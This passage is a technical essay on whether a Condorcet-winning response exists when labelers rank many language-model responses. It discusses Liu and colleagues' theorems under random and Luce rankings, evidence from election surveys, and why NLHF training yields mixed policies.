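Asking more people doesn't make a winner easier to find, because under the random ranking model the population is split exactly 50–50 on every pair of responses. A larger panel reflects the population more accurately, as in any poll, but here that only brings every vote share closer to one half. With 10,000 labelers, a typical margin is about 100 votes, or 1 percent of the panel. With a million labelers, it is about 1,000 votes, or 0.1 percent.

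A majority vote still produces a winner in each of these pairwise contests, however narrow the margin, and sometimes one response wins them all. The population as a whole does not favor that response. If a second panel of the same size also had a response that won every contest, it would be the same response with probability only 1/n.

The result therefore depends on the population being exactly balanced between responses, as well as on the number of responses. If the population favored one response over every other, even slightly, its expected lead would grow in proportion to m, while the random part of the margin would grow only like √m. With a fixed number of responses and enough labelers, that response would almost certainly be the Condorcet winner.

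## Does the result hold when some responses are better than others?

The random ranking model treats all responses as equally good. In practice, some answers are clearly better than others, and labelers tend to agree on which. Liu and colleagues therefore use the Luce model, in which better responses tend to rank higher. They prove that for a fixed panel, the probability of a winning response still falls toward zero as the number of responses grows, at almost the same rate as under random rankings. But all labelers in the Luce model share the same underlying preferences, so the best response will almost always win if the panel is large enough.

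### The Luce model

Each response i has a positive weight wᵢ. A labeler builds a ranking from the top down, choosing the first response with probability proportional to its weight, then the second from those that remain, and so on. A ranking i₁, i₂, …, iₙ therefore has probability

w_i₁/(w_i₁ + … + w_iₙ) × w_i₂/(w_i₂ + … + w_iₙ) × … × w_iₙ₋₁/(w_iₙ₋₁ + w_iₙ).

Suppose response A has weight 2, and B and C each have weight 1. The ranking ABC has probability 2/4 × 1/2 = 1/4, while CBA has probability 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. If all weights are equal, every ranking has probability 1/n!, as in the random ranking model.

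Random scores can produce the same distribution of rankings. Each labeler gives response i a score from an exponential distribution with mean 1/wᵢ, independently of all other scores, and ranks the responses from lowest score to highest. Response i has the lowest score with probability wᵢ divided by the total weight, which matches the first choice in the formula. Because exponential variables are memoryless, once the lowest score is known, the amounts by which the other scores exceed it have the same distributions as the original scores. Second place therefore follows the same rule among the remaining responses.

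Statisticians usually call this the Plackett-Luce model. Liu and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing their model with it, because they think of Plackett-Luce as an extension of the Bradley-Terry model, but the ranking formula is the same.

### The same rate with unequal weights

Let there be n + 1 responses with weights between a and b, and at least three labelers. As before, l is m/2, rounded up. The upper bound of Liu and colleagues on the probability of a winner has three terms. The largest for very large n is

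(m + 1)(n + 1) n^(−m/l) (ln n)^(2m/l) (ln n + 1)^m (2b/a)^(2m).

Their lower bound is

c (a/b)^m (n + 1) n^(−m/l) / [2^(m + m/l) K^(m/l)],

where K is the number of ways to choose l labelers out of m, and c is a constant that their proof puts at a little under one half. If a, b and m stay fixed as n grows, both bounds are of order n^(1−m/l), apart from powers of ln n in the upper one. The exponents are therefore the same as for random rankings. Unequal weights affect only the constant, and possibly the logarithmic factors.

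Liu and colleagues call this surprising, and write that a winner becomes unlikely even when most labelers choose the same ranking. The theorem doesn't cover that case when n is large, because with weights between a and b, a labeler ranks any given response first with probability at most b/(b + na), which goes to zero. As n grows, no response stays a popular first choice, so no complete ranking stays popular either.

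The proof of the upper bound starts by letting Xⱼ be the number of responses that labeler j ranks above response A. If A wins, no other response can be above it in l of the rankings, so the l largest sets of responses ranked above A have no member in common.

1. Suppose the product of the l largest X's is at least n^(l−1)(ln n)². Random sets of these sizes, drawn from n rivals, would have at least (ln n)² members in common on average. The probability that they have none falls faster than any power of n. Unequal weights don't help A here, because strong rivals tend to appear in all the sets at once.
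2. A therefore has a realistic chance only if the product is smaller, which requires it to be near the top of the rankings. With bounded weights, a labeler places A in the top share s of the ranking with probability at most roughly a constant times s. The probability that the product is small enough is then about n^(−m/l), up to logarithms.

Summing over the n + 1 responses gives the rate. For the lower bound, all m of A's scores are below a suitable constant times n^(−1/l) with probability of order n^(−m/l). When they are, the expected number of rivals that beat A is at most 1/2, so A wins with probability at least 1/2.

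### What the bounds say at realistic sizes

For three labelers and equal weights, the full upper bound is

256(n + 1) n^(−3/2) (ln n)³ (ln n + 1)³ + 6(n + 1)/n² + e³(n + 1)¹³ [exp(−3(ln n)²/16) + exp(−(ln n)²/4)].

An upper bound on a probability is informative only if it is below 1. At n = 100, this bound is about 5 × 10²⁵. Its first term drops below 1 at around 10²⁶ responses, but its last term keeps the whole bound above 1 until about 1.6 × 10³⁰ responses. The actual probability of a winner is then about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the best response has twice the weight of the worst, the bound drops below 1 only at about 10³⁷ responses. For five labelers with equal weights, it does so at about 10⁷³ responses.

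The lower bound is also far from the actual value, though less so than the upper bound. For three labelers with equal weights, it is about 0.004/√n, while the actual value is about 2.8/√n. At 100 responses, the two theorems place the probability of a winner between 0.0004 and 1, and it is actually 0.26. The theorems establish how the probability eventually declines, but they don't give a usable estimate for any realistic list of responses.

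The derivation for random rankings can supply that estimate. What follows is an extension of it to unequal weights, not a published theorem. If labeler j gives response i a small score uⱼ, a rival k has a lower score with probability 1 − exp(−w_k uⱼ), or about w_k uⱼ. The rival therefore beats response i with probability about w_k^l e_l(u), where e_l is the elementary symmetric polynomial from before. Response i's scores have density close to wᵢ^m near zero. Repeating the integration and adding over all responses gives

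P(a winner exists) ≈ C × (sum of all wᵢ^m) / (sum of all wᵢ^l)^(m/l),

with the same constant C as for equal weights. For three labelers, this is 2.784 times the sum of the cubed weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights to the power 3/2.

Unequal weights always raise this estimate, because the m-th powers emphasize large weights more than the l-th powers do. If half the responses have weight 3 and half have weight 1, three labelers are only 25 percent more likely to have a winner than if all weights were equal. A small group of much better responses raises the probability more. Among 10,000 responses, giving 100 of them weight 10 and the rest weight 1 raises it from 0.028 to about 0.11. If the 100 have weight 100 instead, the probability is nearly the same as if the other 9,900 didn't exist.

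This matters for the claim that a language model has practically unlimited responses to choose from. Most possible strings are poor answers or nonsense, which hardly affect whether a winner exists. They count fully in the theorem only because it assumes a limit on how much worse they can be. If the best response has at most nine times the weight of the worst, for example, every labeler has at least a 10 percent chance of preferring the worst to the best. Such a limit is reasonable for many good answers to an open question, but not for all possible strings.

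### One favored response

Liu and colleagues tested their rate, n^(−m/l), in simulations where one response, the favorite, had a weight from 1 to e^0.5 (about 1.65) and every other response had weight 1. They simulated a million panels for each setting, with three to six labelers per panel and 100 to 400 responses. The favorite won about as often as the rate predicts.

These simulations measure how often the favorite wins, not how often any response wins. When all the weights are equal, multiplying the first rate by the number of responses gives the second. With a favorite, the simulations leave out wins by ordinary responses, which account for nearly all wins at these sizes. By the estimate above, a favorite of weight 1.65 is about 4.5 times as likely as an ordinary response to win with three labelers, but its chance of winning among 100 responses is still only about 1 percent. The simulations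 are good evidence that the rate applies at realistic sizes, where the proven bound does not, but they test only mild differences in quality.

With three labelers, a favorite of weight w can keep winning against n rivals of weight 1 only if w grows like √n. A winner has to be in about the top 1/√n of every labeler's ranking, and the favorite's typical score of 1/w puts it in about the top 1/w.

If w = c√n for some constant c, the favorite's probability of winning approaches

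the expected value of exp(−(T₁T₂ + T₁T₃ + T₂T₃)/c²),

where the three T's are independent exponential variables with mean 1. This follows from writing the favorite's scores as Tⱼ/w. The limit is about 29 percent for c = 1 and 60 percent for c = 2. With 10,000 rivals, these correspond to weights of 100 and 200.

A labeler prefers a favorite with weight 100 to any given rival with probability 100/101, or about 99 percent. But there are so many rivals that the labeler ranks the favorite first only about 1 percent of the time. With thousands of alternatives and three labelers, a response that almost everyone prefers to any particular alternative can still lose, because there will probably be some rival that two of the three labelers prefer to it.

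The required weight falls as the panel grows. With m labelers and n rivals, it scales like n^(1/l), where l is the number of labelers needed for a majority. For 10,000 rivals, this is 100 with three labelers, about 22 with five and 10 with seven. With enough labelers, a slight advantage is sufficient.

### Labelers who don't follow the model

Some labelers may not fit the Luce model. Liu and colleagues allow k of the m labelers to rank the responses in any way, even by coordinating with one another, as long as their rankings are independent of the other labelers' rankings. If k is less than m − l, the probability of a winner still goes to zero, at least as fast as n^(1−(m−k)/l) up to logarithmic factors. With seven labelers, this bound weakens from n^(−3/4) to n^(−1/2) when one labeler is arbitrary and to n^(−1/4) when two are.

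In the paper's summary, the condition is that more than half of the labelers follow the Luce model. That is correct for even panels, but for odd panels the corollary requires one more than a bare majority. At least four labelers in a panel of five must follow the model, and all three in a panel of three.

The exponent is also pessimistic in at least one case. When weights are equal, one labeler with an arbitrary ranking doesn't change the probability of a Condorcet winner. We can rename the responses so that this labeler's ranking is 1, 2, 3 and so on, which leaves the other rankings uniformly random and doesn't affect whether a response wins. The probability is therefore the same whatever ranking this labeler gives, so it equals the probability when all the rankings are random.

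The corollary has to limit the number of exceptions, because any response that a majority ranks first is a Condorcet winner. It covers a minority with unusual preferences, but not a population in which most people share preferences more strongly than bounded weights allow.

### In a large panel, the best response wins

A Luce labeler prefers response i to response j with probability

wᵢ/(wᵢ + wⱼ).

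This is the probability that i's exponential score is lower than j's. If we define r = ln w for each response, the expression becomes 1/(1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)), which is the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose a whole population consists of independent labelers with the same weights. The share who prefer i to j is then wᵢ/(wᵢ + wⱼ), which is more than one half whenever i has the higher weight. The population's majority relation therefore ranks the responses by weight and contains no cycle. For any number of responses, the one with the highest weight is the Condorcet winner unless another has the same weight.

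Liu and colleagues prove a result of this kind in Theorem 3.4. If human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and there are no ties, a winning response always exists, and both RLHF and NLHF put all their probability on it. They also prove, in Theorem 3.2, that under the Luce model a winner almost never exists. Both theorems are correct, because Theorem 3.4 concerns the underlying preference probabilities and Theorem 3.2 concerns the votes of m people who draw rankings from them. Liu and colleagues don't point out that the two models have the same pairwise probabilities.

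For example, if a favorite has weight 1.5 and 99 other responses have weight 1, each labeler prefers the favorite to a given rival with probability 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. By the estimate above, a panel of three has a winner only about 26 percent of the time, and the favorite wins less than 1 percent of the time.

As the panel grows, the probability that the favorite fails to beat a given rival shrinks exponentially. It is at most exp(−2m × 0.1²) = exp(−0.02m) by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent votes can stray from its expected value. Adding this bound over the 99 rivals, the probability that the favorite fails against at least one of them is at most 99 exp(−0.02m). This is below 1 percent once m is greater than ln(9,900)/0.02, which is about 460. With 461 labelers, the favorite is the Condorcet winner more than 99 percent of the time.

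The same calculation for other weights and numbers of rivals gives the panel sizes below. Each gives the favorite at least a 99 percent chance of winning, though a smaller panel might also be enough.

| Rivals | Favorite's weight 1.1 | Favorite's weight 1.5 | Favorite's weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 8,100 | 460 | 74 |
| 9,999 | 12,200 | 690 | 111 |
| 999,999 | 16,200 | 920 | 147 |

The required number of labelers grows with the logarithm of the number of responses, so going from about a hundred rivals to a million only doubles it. For a fixed number of labelers, the limit of Liu and colleagues applies only when the number of responses is enormous. With 10,000 labelers and a favorite of weight 1.5, the favorite wins at least 99 percent of the time against up to about 10⁸⁴ rivals of weight 1.

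The probability of a winner therefore goes to zero if the panel is fixed and the number of responses grows, but to one if the list of responses is fixed and the panel grows. Under random rankings, the order of these limits matters less. In Pittel's theorem, the probability goes to zero even though the panel grows much faster than the list of responses.

The calculation for the Luce model is a derivation from standard inequalities, but similar results exist for other models. Caizergues and colleagues study large electorates under the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more swaps of neighboring candidates it takes to reach it from a reference ranking. As the electorate grows, the candidate at the top of the reference ranking wins with probability approaching 1. They call this limit "trivial" and contribute a formula for how fast the probability approaches it. For three candidates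 and 99 voters, when each swap halves a ranking's probability, the formula gives the top candidate only about a 3 in 10,000 chance of failing to win.

Their general method applies when voters draw their rankings independently from the same distribution and every ranking has a positive probability. This includes Luce labelers. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari had earlier studied the large-electorate limit for arbitrary distributions over rankings. Neither paper compares its results with that of Liu and colleagues.

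Liu and colleagues' theorem on Condorcet cycles is about a growing number of responses. At least one later paper, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026), mistakenly cites it for the claim that a cycle becomes almost certain "as the annotator pool grows". Under the Luce model with a fixed list of responses and no equal weights, cycles disappear as the number of annotators grows.

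### When the best responses are nearly equal

The example with a single favorite suits the large-panel argument because one response is clearly better than the rest. A language model can often produce several answers of nearly equal quality, including paraphrases of one another. In that case, a population winner still exists in theory, but a panel may need to be very large to find it.

Suppose 100 responses have weights spaced evenly from 1 to 2. The best has weight 2 and the second best about 1.99, so labelers prefer the best to the second best only 50.13 percent of the time. The panel needs about 840,000 labelers for the best response to win just that contest with 99 percent probability. With n responses spaced evenly over the same range, the gap between the top two shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the required panel grows like n².

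A smaller panel could still have a winner, since the second-best response might beat all the others. But among the leading responses, the votes would be close to what random rankings produce. The random ranking result is therefore more relevant to nearly equivalent answers than to a set with one clear favorite. It also matters less which answer the model gives when the answers are nearly equivalent.

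### How many labelers does training represent?

Liu and colleagues hold the number of labelers fixed because only finitely many people provide labels, however many responses there are. They leave open the case in which both numbers grow. Their argument reasonably describes data collection, since no developer can ask a whole population to rank every response. But a finite panel can still be large, and the trained model may reflect the preferences of a different number of people than the number who provided labels.

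*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) argues that differences between voting and RLHF may change what results from voting theory mean for training. One difference is that an election counts every voter's complete ballot, whereas preference data contain scattered judgments. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the data as sparse comparisons from a small group of evaluators, so a preference model trained on them has to generalize to new responses, new prompts and a broader population of users. The paper defines the preference between two responses as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one to the other, and uses these population probabilities as the payoffs in the NLHF game.

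Suppose each pair goes to one randomly chosen person, whose label is a single noisy vote. A preference model that predicts these votes as accurately as possible estimates the share of the population that prefers each response in a pair, even with only one vote per pair. If labelers follow the Luce model, these shares are Bradley-Terry probabilities, and the response with the largest Luce weight is the Condorcet winner.

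Collecting a few votes on each pair doesn't change this. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers record only the majority's choice, not how the votes were split. If 60 percent of the population prefers A to B, a random panel of three has a majority for A 64.8 percent of the time. The majority labels exaggerate the preference for A, but they still favor A on average. As long as different people judge different pairs and the model generalizes well, it still learns the population's majority relation.

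The fixed-panel result would apply more directly if the same few people judged everything and the model learned each person's complete ranking. But it couldn't learn those rankings from a sparse sample under the Luce model, because each labeler's score for one response is independent of their scores for all the others. Knowing how someone ranked a thousand answers would reveal nothing about how their view of the next answer differs from the shared preferences. The model could learn only the shared weights, which imply a winner. Real labelers have consistent tastes that a model can learn, such as a preference for short answers, but modeling those tastes requires something other than independent Luce scores.

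The preference model may also fit the individual labels too closely. If a different person judges each pair and all weights are equal, the labels are independent coin tosses, and a winner is even rarer than with a panel of three people who each rank every response. A model that reproduced those labels could have no winning response, and NLHF would then mix its answers. But the mixture would result from who happened to judge each pair, not from any lasting disagreement between people.

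Most of this argument assumes that everyone shares the same weights. Dong and colleagues let each annotator have different ones. The combined preferences can then form a cycle, even though each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model. A simple example has three groups of equal size with the following weights.

| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

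In groups 1 and 3, 75 percent of people prefer A to B, but in group 2 only 10 percent do. Overall, 53.3 percent prefer A, so A beats B. By the same calculation, B beats C and C beats A, each with 53.3 percent. A larger random sample is more likely to show this cycle, because the population has no winner. Whether a winning response exists for a large population therefore depends on how people's preferences differ, and the Luce model with shared weights omits those differences.

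## How often does a winner exist when preferences have real structure?

Real people's preferences are neither uniformly random nor identical, and how they differ strongly affects whether a Condorcet winner exists. If three labelers rank 100 responses, a winning response is certain to exist under one kind of structure but has a 3 percent chance under another. National electorates nearly always have a Condorcet winner. There is almost no direct evidence on how often one exists when people rank many responses to the same prompt.

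### Responses on a line

Suppose the answers to the question about a job abroad differ only in how strongly they recommend taking the job. Each labeler has a favorite answer on this scale and, of two answers on the same side of that favorite, prefers the nearer one. Voting theorists call such preferences single-peaked.

When preferences are single-peaked and the number of labelers is odd, a Condorcet winner always exists. If the labelers are ordered from left to right by their favorite responses, the winner is the middle labeler's favorite, M. The middle labeler and everyone before them have favorites at M or to its left, so they all prefer M to any response on its right, and together they are a majority. The same argument works for responses to the left of M. It holds for any number of responses, so adding more never makes a winner less likely. With an even number of labelers, the favorite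 of either middle labeler is unbeaten, though it may tie.

The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, which form a cycle, cannot be single-peaked. When rankings are single-peaked, the middle of any three responses on the line is never ranked last, but A, B and C are each last in one of these rankings.

A winner is no longer guaranteed when responses differ in two ways, such as length and caution. Suppose each labeler prefers responses closer to an ideal point in the plane, and the ideal points of three labelers form a triangle. Any response lies off at least one side of the triangle. Moving it toward the nearest point on that side brings it closer to the ideal points of the two labelers at the ends, so a majority prefers the new response. Every response therefore loses to some other possible response. If responses are drawn at random from a region around the triangle, any given response loses to a new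 draw with probability at least some fixed δ > 0. The probability of a winner among n responses is then at most n(1 − δ)^(n−1), which goes to zero as n grows.

For example, if the triangle is equilateral and responses are spread evenly inside the circle through its corners, about 17 percent of them beat the one at the center. This figure comes from a derivation for three labelers, not from a published theorem about language models. For larger panels, the economist Charles Plott showed in 1967 that a winner in several dimensions generally requires the ideal points to be symmetric around it, and exact symmetry is unlikely. Structured preferences therefore don't guarantee a winner when a small panel compares very many responses.

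### Uniform rankings are not the worst case

Sauermann also found the lowest possible probability of a winner when labelers draw their rankings independently from the same distribution. This minimum occurs when the n responses are arranged in a circle and each labeler ranks them clockwise from a random starting point. With three responses, the possible rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB.

Suppose three labelers pick three different starting points. Each starting response loses to the previous starting response around the circle, by two votes to one. Every other response loses unanimously to the nearest starting response before it. So there is no winner unless at least two labelers pick the same starting point, which happens with probability

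1 − (n − 1)(n − 2)/n² = (3n − 2)/n².

No other distribution gives a lower probability of a winner. Whenever two of the three labelers have the same first choice, that response wins. They are most likely to have three different first choices when every response is equally likely to come first, as it is here.

| Responses | Minimum for 3 labelers | Uniform rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.778 | 0.944 |
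| 9 | 0.309 | 0.701 |
| 25 | 0.117 | 0.475 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.258 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.086 |

For larger odd panels, the minimum is the probability that a majority of labelers pick the same starting point. With five labelers and 100 responses, this is about 0.001.

Gehrlein had argued that uniform rankings make a winner least likely. He reasoned that the paradox should be most common when voters are evenly split on every pair of candidates, which he called "a generally valid claim". Sauermann's result disproves this claim. In her distribution, labelers are far from evenly split, because each one prefers a response to the next one around the circle with probability (n − 1)/n, or 99 percent for 100 responses. A larger panel makes the cycle more likely. With three responses and 101 labelers, a winner exists less than 0.1 percent of the time, compared with about 91 percent under uniform rankings.

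As Sauermann notes, Tsetlin and co-authors proved a narrower version of Gehrlein's claim, that uniform rankings are the worst case for three candidates if the underlying majority preferences contain no cycle. They conjectured the same for more candidates. So whether uniform rankings are a pessimistic assumption depends on whether the population's majority preferences contain a cycle, which is an empirical question.

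Simulations can't settle how often a Condorcet winner exists, because their results depend on the model that generates the votes. *Map of Elections* (2024) describes 480 artificial elections with 100 candidates each, generated from many models. A Condorcet winner existed in 264 of them, but in only one of those with uniformly random rankings.

### Elections and surveys

The broadest survey evidence comes from *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025), which used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, with about 1,730 respondents per election. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and the study converted these ratings into rankings. A cycle prevented a winner in none of the 212 parliamentary elections and in one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011. If preferences were random, a large electorate choosing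 among six parties would lack a winner about 31 percent of the time.

A survey can show a cycle that doesn't exist in the population, or miss one that does. Barbaro and Kurella therefore resampled the respondents in each survey 10,000 times and, separately, added random noise to the ratings. In the Peruvian case, 74 percent of the resamples had no cycle, and the cycle disappeared when they weighted the responses to correct for underrepresented groups of voters. They also checked all 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates and found cycles in five, or 0.06 percent, compared with the almost 9 percent that random rankings would produce.

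Their explanation is that preferences are roughly single-peaked. In the Dutch election of 2017, for example, the centrist party D66 led the conservative VVD by only 15 respondents, and the VVD led the left-wing GroenLinks by 8. Reversing both results would have created a cycle. But the only ranking that contributes to both reversals is GroenLinks first, VVD second and D66 last, and 5 percent of respondents held it. D66 lies between the other two parties, so most people who prefer GroenLinks to the VVD also prefer D66 to the VVD. Sampling error that produces one reversal therefore tends to prevent the other.

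Preferences don't have to be exactly single-peaked for a Condorcet winner to exist. In most of the surveys, two or three underlying dimensions were needed to account for the ratings, yet winners still existed. But the surveys had at most nine alternatives, which may be too few for multiple dimensions to prevent a winner.

*BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) counted winners in actual ranked ballots. The online polls in the table come from a free voting service, and their averages cover only polls that had a winner. The last row comes from *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (Boehmer and Schaar, 2022).

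| Source | Who or what votes | Alternatives | Votes | Cases with a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barbaro and Kurella | Survey respondents | Up to 9 | 1,730 on average | 252 of 253 |
| Todd and Volić, United States | Voters | 5 on average | 70,794 on average | 536 of 538 |
| Todd and Volić, Scotland | Voters | 7 on average | 5,125 on average | 1,056 of 1,070 |
| Todd and Volić, Australia | Voters | 6 on average | 48,475 on average | 328 of 328 |
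| Todd and Volić, online polls | Poll participants | 9 on average | 33 on average | 73.6% of 22,309 |
| Boehmer and Schaar | Mostly weeks, races or indicators | 15 | 30 | 86% |

Official ballot counts have no sampling error, so the few cycles in them are real, though the margins can be very small. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by only 46. Opinion polls occasionally show cycles too. *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001) found one in a poll on whom Danes wanted as prime minister.

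Ties may matter more than cycles. Barbaro and Kurella cite a study by Desai and Kalandrakis of 196 parliamentary elections, which found that most had no strict winner but all had at least one unbeaten party.

The online polls have fewer voters and more choices than national elections, which makes them more like a labeling panel. About a quarter of them have no winner. Under random rankings of nine choices, a large electorate with an odd number of voters would have no winner about 45 percent of the time, so the polls fall between random rankings and national elections. The comparison is rough because the polls vary widely in size and some lack a winner due to ties. Andrew Myers, who runs the service, found cycles in 17 percent of polls with at least 10 votes but in only 2.1 percent of those with at least 100.

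Small panels can produce cycles by chance. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) describes simulations in which voters' ideal points come from a normal distribution. As in the Luce model, an infinite population of such voters has no cycle, but samples from it sometimes do, smaller ones more often.

Boehmer and Schaar's data have more alternatives, but few of the votes are people's opinions. In their Formula 1 data, for instance, each vote is a race or a lap that ranks the drivers by time. Most of the data sets have a winner, although only 1.3 percent are strictly single-peaked. Only 37 percent of the city rankings have a winner. The votes there are indicators of quality of life, some of which conflict, since big cities tend to have good health care but also more pollution. With random rankings of 15 alternatives, a large electorate has a winner 39 percent of the time,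 and a panel of 30 has one less often because of ties.

Conflicting criteria also produce cycles when language models are ranked. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The alternatives were 23 language models, and the votes were rankings by metrics such as accuracy, speed and answer length. The count includes any subject where a search over sets of three metrics found a cycle. The cycles show that no single ranking of the models agrees with every majority of metrics, but they aren't evidence about people's preferences.

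### People judging model responses

Developers rarely have the same few people compare every response to a prompt, so their data usually can't show whether a panel has a winner.

*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) comes fairly close. Six annotators compared answers from six models to each of 20 prompts. Each answer was compared with only two of the other five, so the data can't establish a winner. They do show that the annotators' preferences were related. After the researchers excluded one annotator who agreed less with the rest, most of the remaining disagreements were between someone who called a tie and someone who chose one answer. When two annotators both chose an answer, their agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and independent random rankings would give about zero.

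In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), three annotators judged which responses to each of 107 prompts were acceptable. For 79 percent of the prompts, at least two of the three accepted more than one response. These judgments measure acceptance, not preference, so they can't be used to identify cycles or winners. A person who finds two responses equally acceptable may still have to rank one higher, and that choice could be close to random.

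*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares models over many prompts, using votes from LMArena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. In the pooled votes, no other model had a majority against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the voters used different prompts, and a model can win overall even if many individual prompts have no winning response. The pooled result also hid differences between language groups. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, the language groups of two randomly drawn users favored different models 42 to 47 percent of the time.

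Some data sets contain cycles because researchers selected for them. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) took three responses to the same prompt, compared one pair on honesty, another on helpfulness and the third on honesty again, and kept only the triples whose comparisons formed a cycle. Such data is useful for testing whether a preference model can represent cycles, but it doesn't show how often majority preferences form a cycle.

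### When a single AI judge contradicts itself

Developers often use a language model instead of people to judge responses. Such a judge can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. This isn't a Condorcet cycle, because it comes from a single judge rather than a majority vote, but it would still matter for training if the judge's verdicts replaced the panel's votes.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports such contradictions when GPT-4-Turbo compared the outputs of three models. The contradictions were generally more common when the models were closer in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, contradicted itself more often, whether or not the models were close. The proposed explanation is that it couldn't tell good outputs from bad ones and so relied on biases. Much stronger models have since replaced both judges, so these rates may not apply to current judges.

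Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, studied noise by having LLMs rank people who needed housing or emergency care. They counted the cycles among sets of three people in a single run and, separately, compared the final rankings from repeated runs. Llama had the fewest cycles within a run, but Qwen gave the most stable rankings between runs. A judge with few cycles therefore won't necessarily give the same ranking again.

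The votes of several AI judges aren't necessarily independent either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found strongly correlated errors among nine judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91 percent of the time, far less often than independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been.

The number of cycles is also a poor guide to whether a winner exists. When three people rank 100 responses at random, only about one in 18 sets of three responses forms a cycle, yet there is usually no winner. In their proof about cycles, Liu and colleagues divide the responses into separate groups of three, whose outcomes are independent. With 33 such groups, the chance that at least one forms a cycle is 1 − (17/18)³³, or about 85 percent. Studies that report only the share of sets of three that form cycles therefore don't show how often there is a winner.

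### Facts, opinions and a missing experiment

If a prompt has a correct answer, labelers who know it will usually prefer correct responses to incorrect ones. When only one response is correct, it should win. But a model can phrase the same fact in many ways, and agreement about the fact doesn't determine which correct phrasing wins.

The election surveys are evidence against the general claim that rankings are nearly uniform on questions of opinion, which Liu and colleagues defend. Few subjects divide people more than politics, yet Barbaro and Kurella could reject a uniform distribution of ranks for 1,422 of 1,429 parties and candidates. People can disagree strongly and still have a winner if their disagreements follow a common pattern. Matters of taste, such as which of a hundred poems is best, may have no pattern as simple as left and right, so the surveys don't settle whether rankings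 are nearly uniform there.

No published study appears to measure how often a human panel has a winning response among the hundreds or thousands of responses that the theorem concerns. A small experiment would be feasible. Three people could judge 100 responses to one prompt in a knockout, where the majority's choice in each contest meets the next response. A winning response can't lose, so only the last survivor could be one. The panel would then compare it with every response it hadn't yet met. This takes at most 197 contests, or 591 individual judgments, instead of the 14,850 needed to compare every pair. Over 100 such prompts, random rankings would give about 26 winners, and single-peaked preferences would give 100. Repeating some of the comparisons with the same people would show how much of any difference from these figures was noise.

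## Why does a model trained on pairwise preferences mix its answers when no response wins?

If no response beats all the others, each response loses to at least one other. A model that always gives the same response therefore does badly against an opponent that picks a response that beats it. NLHF trains a policy to do as well as possible against the strongest opponent, so the policy has to vary its responses when there is no winner. RLHF and several other methods learn from the same pairwise comparisons but don't train against the strongest opponent, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

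### The game for one prompt

Suppose 100 labelers rank three responses, with 45 ranking them ABC, 15 BCA, 25 CAB and 15 CBA. Each entry below is the share of labelers who prefer the row's response to the column's. A response against itself counts as an even split.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 45% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| C | 55% | 40% | 50% |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so there is no winner.

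In the NLHF game, one policy, π, draws a row and the opposing policy, π′, draws a column. The payoff to π is the average of the entries, weighted by how often each combination comes up:

P(π ≻ π′) = sum over all i and j of π(i) π′(j) P(i ≻ j).

A policy that always answers A gets 45 percent in the worst case, because the opponent can always answer C. Always answering B gets 30 percent, and always answering C gets 40 percent. Giving each answer a third of the time also gets only 45 percent, because the opponent can always answer A, so a mixed policy needs the right proportions to do better.

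The largest share of the vote that π can guarantee against every opponent is exactly 1/2, whatever the table. If π is chosen first, the opponent can be the same policy, and a policy gets exactly half the vote against itself, so π can't guarantee more than 1/2. If the opponent is chosen first, π can match it and get at least 1/2. The best achievable share is the same in either order by von Neumann's minimax theorem, which applies to zero-sum games with mixed strategies, so it must be 1/2.

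A policy that gets at least 1/2 against every opponent is therefore a solution of the game. Two policies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its policy alone, exactly when both are solutions.

### When is the solution a single response?

Liu and colleagues proved that, when there are no ties, a single response is a solution only if it is the Condorcet winning response, and in that case it is the only solution.

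Suppose W is the winner. A policy that always answers W gets half the vote against W and more than half against anything else, so it is a solution. Any other policy sometimes gives a different response. Against an opponent that always answers W, it gets half the vote when it answers W and less than half when it doesn't. Its average is below 1/2, so it isn't a solution.

If there is no winner, each response loses to some other response, so a model that always gives it gets less than half the vote against that rival. No single response is therefore a solution. The minimax theorem guarantees that a solution exists, so it must be a mixture of responses.

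The mixture needs at least three responses. If a policy used only A and B, and A beat B, an opponent could always answer A. The policy would get half the vote when it answered A and less than half when it answered B.

With an odd number of labelers, the mixture always contains an odd number of responses. The vote margin between any two responses is odd in this case. The mixture never has a negative expected margin against any response, and its average margin against itself is zero, so its expected margin against each response it contains must be zero. For a mixture of k responses, this gives k equations whose coefficients form a k-by-k table of margins, with zeros on the diagonal and odd numbers elsewhere. If k is even, the determinant of this table is odd and therefore not zero, so no probabilities that add up to one satisfy the equations. Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton proved in 1997 that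 the mixture is also unique when the number of labelers is odd.

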